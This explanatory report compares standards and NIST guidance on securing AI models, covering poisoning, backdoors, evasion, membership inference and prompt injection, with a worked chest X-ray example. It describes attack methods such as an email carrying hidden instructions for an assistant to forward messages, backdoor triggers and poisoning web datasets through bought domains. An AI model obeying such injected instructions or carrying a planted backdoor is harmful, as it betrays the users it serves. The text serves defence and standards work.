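# Standards bodies' guidance on defending AI models against attack and privacy loss

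## Standards bodies, their documents and the attacks they address

An AI model that learns from data takes its behaviour from that data rather than from rules written by a programmer, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. An attacker who slips material into the training data can change how the model later behaves. One who can only send the model inputs may find an input that produces a wrong answer, or may collect enough answers to work out what the training data contained. Since about 2020, standards bodies (organisations that draft and publish technical standards by an agreed procedure) have been issuing documents on how to defend models against such attacks. These range from little more than glossaries to full European Standards, with requirements that a supplier must meet to claim conformity.

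### Who writes the guidance

International work takes place in JTC 1, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which divides information technology among subcommittees. SC 42 covers artificial intelligence, with a programme that ranges from data and testing to governance. It first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. The members are countries, each with one vote, according to slides on the committee by Diab, who chairs SC 42.

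Both subcommittees work on AI security. SC 42 took on the robustness of neural networks, meaning their ability to keep performing when accidents or attacks change their inputs. SC 27 developed ISO/IEC 27090, the standard on security threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published in October. In October 2019, SC 42 set up a group to work with SC 27, and it was still renewing the group in April 2023.

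Europe has a similar split. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards, JTC 21 writes documents that serve European needs and chiefly support EU legislation, and it considers adopting international texts, including those of SC 42. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent non-profit body, has a separate committee on securing AI, TC SAI. Its tasks are to protect AI systems from exploitation, limit malicious use of AI, use AI to improve cyber defence, and deal with the effects of AI on society and safety (ETSI, 2026). *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a listing by the reseller iTeh, lists 17 documents from the committee so far.

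TC SAI began as an industry specification group, a lighter kind of body that companies can join for one topic. ETSI (2023) said it promoted the group to a technical committee because ETSI's rules bar industry specification groups from doing work that the European Commission has formally requested, and it expected such requests under the EU's AI Act.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association that also publishes standards, plays a smaller role in this guidance. ISO lists it, along with ETSI and the European Commission, among the organisations in liaison with SC 42.

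The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Department of Commerce and not, in the strict sense, a consensus body. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its main text on the subject, sets out a taxonomy of attacks on AI and a vocabulary for them. The six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. Outsiders commented on a draft, and NIST's own Editorial Review Board approved the text on 20 March 2025 without a vote by national delegations. NIST calls its practice guides "consensus-created", but this is a looser consensus than a ballot of countries.

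### What each kind of document commits a user to

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) is a Technical Report, a type of document that collects information and contains no requirements. The industry group had issued a text with the same title about four years earlier. That text, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), carried a disclaimer that it represented the views of the participating members and not necessarily those of all ETSI members.

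A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but in ETSI the technical committee approves it without a national vote. It is therefore quicker to produce than a full standard and has less standing. An example is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), which updates and extends another of the industry group's reports.

The national project page for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, lists the stages of a European Standard (EN) as proposal, drafting, public enquiry, closure of the enquiry and formal vote. The letters "pr" mark a text that has not completed them. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) states on its cover that members must give the finished standard the status of a national standard without changing it. Countries also vote on an International Standard, but each then decides for itself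 whether to adopt it.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that European AI standards may skip the formal vote when the enquiry has a positive outcome, and called the measure exceptional and temporary. The committee will then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a first edition can be published with known objections unresolved.

In a standards document, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Suppose a standard stated that a developer shall record where its training data came from. A developer without such records could not claim conformity, but could if the standard used "should" instead. ETSI bars the word "must" from its documents except in direct citations, which leaves "shall" as the only way to express an obligation. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

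A document's type is a poor guide to how much it demands. ISO/IEC 27090 is an International Standard, yet ISO/IEC describe its scope as providing information on the consequences of AI-specific threats and describing how organisations can detect and mitigate them. Vassilev and colleagues state that the NIST taxonomy is voluntary and has no force of law.

NIST and ETSI offer their texts free, while ISO and the national institutes sell theirs; DIN (2026), the German institute, charged from 149.80 euros for the draft of prEN 18282. The main documents also include ETSI's EN 304 223, a European Standard with baseline security requirements, and a set of control overlays that NIST is preparing. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a page from a software-architecture project, dates the standard to December 2025. The overlays are selections from NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular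 kinds of AI system.

Since 20 October 2026, NIST has used "SI" instead of "AI" on its project page for the overlays, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier publications, and this report continues to use "AI".

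| Document | Body | Date | Status in December 2026 | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 104 221, Problem Statement | ETSI | January 2025 | Published Technical Report | Yes |
| TS 104 050, AI Threat Ontology | ETSI | March 2025 | Published Technical Specification | Yes |
| AI 100-2 E2025, by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | March 2025 | Published, voluntary | Yes |
| EN 304 223, baseline requirements | ETSI | December 2025 | Published European Standard | Yes |
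| prEN 18282, cybersecurity specifications | CEN and CENELEC | May 2026 | Draft; last recorded stage is the public enquiry, to mid-July 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats to AI systems | ISO/IEC | October 2026 | Published International Standard | No |
| SP 800-53 control overlays | NIST | From August 2025 | In preparation: a concept paper and one annotated outline | Yes |

### The attacks

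Documents from different committees can work together only if they use the same terms for the same attacks. The NIST taxonomy's stated purpose is to supply those terms. In it, Vassilev and colleagues split the field into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They write that most industrial uses are still predictive, though generative systems are spreading.

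An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, researchers have made a vision system misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The attacker does not alter the model, and in many image attacks the change to the input is too small for a person to notice.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being built. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or component that others then build on. Either method can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input contains a particular trigger. Researchers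 have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

Poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers gained that control because the systems kept learning from incoming material after release. The systems were Gmail's filter, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the VirusTotal service's malware classifier.

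A confidentiality attack extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a model's outputs. In one such attack, membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the records it trains on, so an unusually small error on one record suggests that the record was among them. NIST classifies all these attacks, including the theft of a company's model, as "privacy" attacks, but acknowledges that people in traditional cybersecurity prefer the term "confidentiality".

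Prompt injection uses instructions to divert a language model from its intended use. It works because an application passes the developer's instructions, the user's text and any retrieved documents to the model in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates commands from other text. The user types the diverting instructions in a direct injection, while in an indirect one a third party places them in something the model will read, and the victim is often the user. For example, an email might contain text telling an email program's assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which database software runs commands hidden in ordinary form data.

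The European texts address much the same attacks. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18282*, the draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. That list does not include prompt injection separately, but arc42 names indirect prompt injection among the risks that EN 304 223 recognises.

### How NIST sorts them

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on each of the two kinds of AI by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the life cycle at which the attack occurs.

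Vassilev and colleagues take three attacker goals from general security practice: making a system unavailable to others, making it perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker (an integrity violation), and obtaining restricted information. For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting round restrictions that the owner has placed on outputs. One technique can serve several goals, and their index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. The index gives each attack an identifier that other documents can cite, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. NIST has flagged an error on the page where the index begins, which is relevant to anyone copying identifiers from it.

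The life cycle has two stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, prompt injection and most confidentiality attacks happen during deployment. Backdoors involve both stages, since the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and present it again later. Training is longer for generative AI and involves more parties. One organisation may gather text from the web, another may train a general model on it, and a third may adapt that model to a product. An attacker can interfere at each hand-over.

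Capabilities concern what the attacker can touch. For predictive AI the taxonomy has six:

- control of some of the training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the inputs at deployment;
- control of the source code;
- access to the model through queries;
- a limit on the attacker's control over training labels, which is really a handicap and matters where someone else does the labelling.

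For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues keep training data control, model control and query access, and add resource control, which is the ability to alter documents or web pages that a model will read while it runs. The email attack uses resource control. It targets a deployed generative system to obtain private information, and the attacker only needs to get a message into the inbox. Checks on who may query the model would not stop this attack, because the attacker never queries it.

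Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, architecture and settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can only send queries. Gray-box attacks lie between. Black-box attacks are the realistic case for a commercial service, and recent techniques typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and testers use them to find out how bad the worst case is. For the same reason, testers use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because attacks that predate a defence are a weak test of it.

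Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude accidental faults, as well as break-ins to the servers that host a model, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because this depends on the application. Their report classifies attacks, but an organisation cannot determine from it alone which defences to buy. NIST plans to update the report every year.

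### Where the stakes are highest

Health care, finance, transport and identity checks recur throughout this literature for two reasons. In some of these fields, a wrong output can injure someone. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and stop signs that a model misclassified as speed limit signs. In other fields, the data are personal, so a leak does harm even when every output is correct. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of medical records.

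Identity checks that use face recognition are exposed to attack, and anyone who fools them can steal from the services they protect. In the second half of 2020, the US verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes, by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Researchers have also shown evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on models in finance and health care that use tables of records, the usual form of data in those fields.

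According to ISO's list, SC 42 has formal links to the ISO committees for health informatics, financial services, intelligent transport and biometrics, and shares a working group with the health informatics committee.

### What NIST says about the limits of defences

Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work. New attacks may defeat these defences, as has happened repeatedly with defences against evasion. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences by designing an adaptive attack for each. Tramèr has shown that detecting an adversarial example is as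 hard as classifying it correctly, so detection does not avoid the difficulty.

Three defences against evasion attacks have held up better. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Randomized smoothing takes a model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input, which gives a guarantee against changes to the input up to a certain size. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's answer stays the same within a given range of inputs. Adversarial training and smoothing usually reduce accuracy, and formal verification does not yet scale to large models.

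Poisoning attacks that reduce a model's overall performance usually show up in routine accuracy figures, but those that change the answer for only a few chosen inputs do not. Vassilev and colleagues call these targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Many backdoor defences assume that the trigger always looks the same, but newer attacks vary its appearance.

Confidentiality has the firmest guarantee. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained model reveals, which by definition limits membership inference. However, it protects only the training data and does not hinder attempts to copy the model.

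Guidance on generative AI is markedly more cautious. Developers can filter inputs and outputs, mark off trusted instructions from untrusted text, or train a model to refuse harmful requests, but as of early 2025 models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. A filter that is a language model can also fall to an attack, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. The caution also has a theoretical basis, a proof that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such a prompt. The theorem does not establish how hard the prompt is to find, which matters a good deal in practice.

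Papers on defences often use different assumptions and methods, so their results cannot be compared. Researchers who propose a defence also seldom put as much effort into breaking it as into developing it. Making a model more robust may also reduce its accuracy or fairness. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring these properties together, and expect that organisations will have to choose among them case by case.

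They still consider testing before release worthwhile, because it closes off many routes of attack and can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. But they do not think testing is enough where the stakes are high. For prompt injection, they suggest designing the system as if the model will at some point follow hostile instructions. A developer might give separate models different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. These measures do not make the model harder to fool, but they reduce the damage a successful attack does.

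## From threat analysis to required measures

An organisation that has worked through NIST's taxonomy knows which attacks its model might face, but not what to do about them. Four other documents address this. EN 304 223 lists duties for those who build and run AI systems. The draft prEN 18282 sets an order of analysis that ends in measures against each type of attack. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice for each threat, and NIST's overlays select safeguards from a catalogue that many organisations already use.

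### ETSI's baseline requirements

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies to AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. It is not meant for academics who build systems purely for research. Its 13 principles fall into five phases of a system's life. Each principle has numbered provisions, and roughly two thirds of these are requirements, marked by the word "shall".

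| Phase | Principles | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 awareness of threats; 2 design for security; 3 threat evaluation and risk management; 4 human responsibility | Assess the AI-specific risks of any external component |
| Development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | Publish cryptographic hashes, so that others can check that a model component is genuine |
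| Deployment | 10 communication with users | Tell users where and how the system will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11 updates; 12 monitoring | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13 disposal | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a model |

ETSI divides these duties among three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. The roles can overlap, so a bank that trains a model for its own use is both developer and system operator. End-users have almost no duties. The standard also has a category of "affected entities", which it oddly defines as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Read literally, this excludes anyone directly harmed by such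 a decision.

Principle 3 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. It only recommends that the analysis address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. Operators must then apply controls to the risks they have found, and may consider factors including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing them. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls an organisation applies.

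Provision 5.1.2-2, under principle 2, requires AI systems to be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It does not list the attacks, specify how strong they should be or give a success rate that would count as withstanding them. A developer could therefore claim to have met it after either trying one old attack on an image classifier or paying a specialist team to attack the classifier for six months.

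Provisions about records and housekeeping are much more exact. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share this documentation with end-users. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments. These provisions still have gaps. For example, operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so an operator could conform without analysing its logs.

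Wired-Gov, a UK site for government news, traces the standard to guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and to the UK government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security. The Code went through a global consultation in 2024. ETSI's committee on securing AI, which ETSI says has members from international organisations, government bodies and the security field, published the material as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI then ran its approval procedure for European Standards from 8 September to 8 December. The standard still contains wording from its origin, since its definition of end-users refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers. According to Wired-Gov, the UK will update its code to match the standard.

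The provisions hardly changed between the April text and EN 304 223. The training and design provisions that ETSI's implementation guide quotes from the April text reappear in the standard almost word for word. One no longer includes the phrase "where necessary", and another refers to "associated" rather than "potential" risks. The main change was in status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

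That guide, TR 104 128, is ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For each provision it describes the threat and then gives example measures for four cases:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's language model;
- a mid-sized company that develops a fraud detector from an openly available classifier;
- a provider of a large language model;
- a small organisation that develops a language model for open release.

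For the provision on withstanding attacks, ETSI proposes threat modelling during design, which means working out systematically how someone might attack the planned system. The organisation building the system then adds standard controls, documents each one and links it to test cases that check whether it works. The fraud-detection company would cover poisoning, evasion, model theft and other privacy attacks, taking its list of threats and controls from the AI Exchange, a catalogue by the security group OWASP. The chatbot builder would check inputs for prompt injection and guard against leaks of sensitive data.

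Some of the other examples are more concrete. The fraud-detection company scans the classifier it started from for harmful code hidden in the model file, and allows only models from its own approved store into production. If it has to explain its decisions, it uses a simpler model instead of a deep network. The small organisation needs no formal risk framework and describes its risk assessment process on a wiki page. ETSI allows other solutions. A separate specification, rather than the guide, covers how to verify conformity.

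### The sequence in prEN 18282

The draft prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is narrower and covers only weaknesses specific to AI, leaving servers, networks and ordinary software to existing security standards. It applies to high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, though suppliers of other systems can use it too. A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft at the European Commission's request to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

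The provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name, first describes the circumstances: the system's purpose, its assets and the conditions in which it operates. CEN and CENELEC distinguish circumstances, which are short-term and particular to a situation, from the environment, which is lasting. For example, a night shift with one doctor on duty is a circumstance, while the hospital's network is part of the environment. A binding annex lists the types of AI-specific asset.

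The provider then identifies vulnerabilities, followed by the threats that could exploit them. From these it derives risks, each a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The results feed into the provider's risk management for the whole system, so the draft does not require a separate process.

The last step is to choose measures. The draft has a separate clause on each of the five problems in its scope, from data poisoning to model flaws. Under each, the provider has to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Both lists repeat the wording of Article 15(5). "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The draft puts threats to generative models under a single heading without these divisions, although it defines direct and indirect prompt injection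 separately. Clauses on testing and documentation follow.

In the introduction, CEN and CENELEC set out four principles for interpreting the rest of the document. Defensive techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than others, so the third principle lets a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable". The provider must justify that measure in the technical documentation, where others can check the reasoning. But the principle does not define "reasonably attainable" or require the substitute to protect as well as the technique it replaces.

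### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, which SC 27 began work on in 2022, is the newest of these texts and requires the least. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by the company IsecT, describes the standard's three main clauses: how to apply information security to AI, how attackers can compromise a system, and how mitigations interact with threats and one another. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. For each, about a page explains what the attack is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. Annexes relate the attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, and cover federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

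A security manager can learn what to ask for from the standard's one page on each threat, but an engineer who has to build the defence will need the research papers in the reference list. The standard is guidance, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt. It has still influenced prEN 18282, which is meant to bind suppliers. CEN and CENELEC took that text's definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from a draft of the standard.

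ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, such as bugs and design flaws, and threats from an organisation's own staff. NIST's taxonomy also leaves out accidents, and a general security programme should catch many of them. Ignoring threats from staff seems more serious, because employees with access to the training data are well placed to poison it.

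### NIST's overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST starts from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which organisations already have. In the catalogue, a control is any safeguard, a broader sense than in prEN 18282. NIST (2026) set out the method for the AI overlays in an annotated outline for a January workshop. NIST's staff first match the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. They then identify the controls that an organisation presumably has in place because they belong to NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Lastly, they tailor controls to a use case by rewording them, suggesting values for details that the catalogue leaves open, or explaining how they apply to AI.

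The outline works through 11 controls as samples and lists nearly 50 more as candidates, including differential privacy. Five of the 11 are already in the baseline. None of them gets new wording, and only one, on vulnerability scanning, gets a suggested value. Organisations should scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and otherwise at intervals they set. The rest of the tailoring is explanation. For example, the control on least privilege limits everyone to the access their work requires. NIST adds that this applies to software as well as people, and suggests giving training pipelines and monitoring tools separate identities.

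Such explanations are useful to a security team that has never run a machine-learning system, but they add few requirements. Under another sample control, an organisation chooses its own quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks, and should not deploy a model that fails them.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of AI agents, and the work of AI developers. Agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision. NIST plans an overview and four volumes of overlays, with one volume covering both agent cases. The volume on predictive AI will use two examples, a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants' CVs.

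The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved that target to the quarter ending in June 2026, with final versions in 2027 if resources allow. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October 2026, the outline was still the latest text on it. The finished overlays will be optional too, so an organisation may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to it.

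NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as IR 8596 or the Cyber AI Profile, is more general than the overlays, which name individual safeguards. It arranges its guidelines under the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a scheme for managing cyber risk in any organisation. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025). Only the first concerns the defence of models. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). It planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May, but the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

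### A worked example: chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The classifier counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so the company follows prEN 18282. The company started from a freely available image model and trained it further on X-rays from six hospitals. The details below are invented to show how the draft's sequence works, and every step could have other answers.

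Radiologists eventually read every X-ray, but one that the classifier rates as normal at night may wait until morning. Some X-rays arrive over the internet from outside clinics. The assets include the training images and their labels, the borrowed model, the finished classifier and the score above which an X-ray moves ahead in the queue.

*Vulnerabilities.* The classifier accepts any image in the right format, whoever sent it. Tiny changes to the pixels can shift its score. The company does not know exactly who trained the borrowed model, or on what data. The classifier also shows its score to four decimal places, which is more precision than radiologists need and would help someone trying to find out whose X-rays were in the training data.

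*Threats.* Someone with access to a clinic's computers could alter an image so that a collapsed lung scores as normal. A dishonest clinic might make a normal lung score as collapsed, to justify treatment it can bill for. The borrowed model could contain a backdoor. A hospital employee could use the scores to test whether an acquaintance's X-ray was among the training images.

The company might judge the first attack unlikely, since it requires access, skill and a motive, but very severe, because a patient could die while waiting. It might judge membership inference less pressing, since only hospital staff can query the classifier. Showing "high", "medium" or "low" instead of the exact score would reduce that risk further with almost no downside.

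*Measures.* For altered images, the company could fill the five headings like this:

- Prevent: train the classifier on altered X-rays with correct labels.
- Detect: score a slightly blurred copy of each image as well, and flag large differences.
- Respond: send flagged images straight to a radiologist and warn the company.
- Resolve: find out where the altered images came from, close that route, and retrain and retest the classifier.
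- Control: let no X-ray wait longer than an hour on the classifier's word alone.

The first two measures are the most technical and the least certain to work, because adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors. The one-hour limit needs no machine learning and still helps the patient if an attacker defeats both. However, it takes up radiologists' time at night, which the hospital bought the classifier to save.

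Suppose that training on altered images makes the classifier miss too many small collapses. The company could argue that the technique is not reasonably attainable for this product and instead accept only images with a digital signature from a known scanner. It would have to justify this substitution in the technical documentation. However, some of the outside clinics have old machines that cannot sign images. If the company exempts those clinics, attackers could still use the route that its own analysis identified as the most dangerous.

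EN 304 223 would require different measures, mainly because it also gives duties to the hospital. Under ETSI's definitions, the hospital is a system operator, so it has to test the classifier before using it, with the company's support, and log its use. It also has to train its staff in AI security and adapt its disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. If it fine-tuned the classifier on its own X-rays, it would also become a developer. Whoever controls the training images, perhaps the six hospitals, would be a data custodian and have to ensure that the classifier's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data.

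The company would also have to tell the hospital about any unsolved weakness, and the hospital would have to tell the radiologists. When the hospital retires the classifier, it has to involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and settings. prEN 18282 has no separate clause for this stage.

EN 304 223 is less demanding about the altered images themselves. The company has to make the classifier withstand attacks, but does not have to work through prevention, detection and the other three headings. The hospital can weigh the cost of each control against its own tolerance for risk, and might decide that the one-hour limit is too expensive.

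A US hospital would find the general controls in NIST's overlays useful, but neither of the two examples for predictive AI is medical. If the hospital rated the classifier as high impact because a missed collapse can kill, it would also have to start from a stricter baseline than the overlays assume.

### The dispute over flexible rules

All these documents leave the choice of technique largely to the organisation. Critics can object that this lets weak defences pass. An organisation that weighs cost against its own tolerance for risk may accept a large risk when someone else would suffer the harm. In the example, the hospital would pay for the one-hour limit, while the patient bears the risk of going without it. A written justification is also a weak safeguard, because a provider could sincerely defend a substitute measure that does not work. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and colleagues,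 broke published defences that their designers presumably thought worked.

Defenders of flexibility reply that a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date, and the same history supports them. If a standard had required one of those broken defences, companies would have had to keep using it until the next revision, and revisions are slow. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, during which chatbots came into general use. EN 304 223 went from specification to standard in eight months, but ETSI still cited the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy in it, when NIST had published a new edition the previous March. An outdated citation does little harm, but a standard that required an outdated defence could leave every supplier with the same weakness.

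This reply justifies leaving the choice of technique open, but not the result. A standard can let suppliers choose their method and still fix what it has to achieve, for example by limiting how often an attacker with stated knowledge and access may succeed in a test. The limit would need revising as attacks improve, but a supplier with a weak defence could not claim to meet it. Choosing a limit is hard because a failure rate that is tolerable in a spam filter would be reckless in the X-ray classifier. This is a reason to set limits separately for each use rather than let each supplier set its own.

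The objection therefore applies most strongly to EN 304 223. The standard sets firm requirements for inventories, hashes and records, where good practice changes slowly, but only vague ones for whether the system can withstand an attack. NIST's sample control on quality metrics has the same weakness, though it matters less in a voluntary text.

The draft prEN 18282 may do better. According to its scope, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal, and one of its testing clauses covers acceptance criteria. If a substitute measure has to meet the same criteria as the technique it replaces, CEN and CENELEC will have answered most of the objection. But if providers may write the criteria themselves, the strictness of the substitution rule will depend on the person who reads the documentation. The clause on acceptance criteria shares one page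 of the draft with four other headings, which leaves little room for numerical limits.

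## Protecting training data and acquired models from poisoning

Many developers, like the X-ray company with its borrowed image model, build on data and models whose origins they do not fully know. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes fully vetting public datasets and outside models as impractical for any single organisation. Under the standards, developers should therefore keep out poisoned data and models where they can, and keep records and backups in case some get through.

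### How poison gets in and why it surfaces late

Developers of large language models collect text from a huge number of websites, and an attacker only needs to control some of the pages to poison the data. Some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy domains on such a list and replace the pages, so that anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's content.

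Later stages of training use material from paid workers or user feedback. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning these stages takes access that ordinary web users do not have. Systems that retrain on their own operating data can be easier to poison. For instance, some systems that detect attacks on industrial plants retrain regularly because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal.

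In the draft prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC define data poisoning broadly enough to include tampering with data that a system looks up while it runs. Under this definition, an attacker who alters a chatbot's document library commits data poisoning even if nobody retrains the model. This kind of poisoning overlaps with indirect prompt injection.

An acquired model may already have been tampered with. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file, from a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Malware scanners are the first defence against malware, but they do not help against a backdoor, which is a learned response to a trigger and contains no malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoors can survive the buyer's fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

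In EN 304 223, ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only "after training (if at all)". A web-sized training set is too large for anyone to read. Even in a small set, checking the labels does not reveal clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves all the labels correct. The finished model then does well in ordinary tests because the test data do not contain the trigger for the poisoned behaviour.

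### What developers have to do with their data

EN 304 223 contains these measures against poisoning:

| Measure | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the developer obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | 5.2.4-2 | shall |
| Record the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection | 5.2.4-2.1 | should |
| Check and clean data and inputs | 5.2.1-4.1 | shall |
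| Keep development and tuning in separate environments | 5.2.2-3 | shall |
| Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | 5.2.4-1.2 | shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | 5.2.3-3 | shall |
| Be able to restore a known good state | 5.2.1-3.1 | should |

The last of the five headings under model poisoning in the draft prEN 18282 is "Control - Impact limitation", which suggests that the drafters expect some tampered models to get through.

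A record of source and date helps a developer investigate a poisoning attack, though it does not stop one. If a researcher reports that a website served poisoned pages for two weeks in March, a developer that logged addresses and times can check whether it collected any of them. This would not be possible if the developer had only noted "public web data, spring", although that note might still meet the requirement in 5.2.4-2. It seems odd that ETSI only recommends recording the exact details, since they make the record useful.

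The lookup depends on someone reporting the attack. Poison forensics, which doesn't need an outside report, traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training records that caused it. It only works if the developer has kept the training data.

Data-cleaning methods rely on poisoned records looking different from the rest. One early method excludes a record if adding it to the training set makes the model less accurate. Another groups records by the model's internal response to them, on the theory that poisoned ones will form their own cluster. Vassilev and colleagues report that such methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data. They also cite work by Severi and colleagues in which clustering and a related statistical test failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. They warn that poisoned records may be very difficult to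 find in a large text corpus.

EN 304 223 requires developers to repeat the cleaning whenever they update a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This is sensible, since the attacks on Gmail's filter and Tay exploited such updates.

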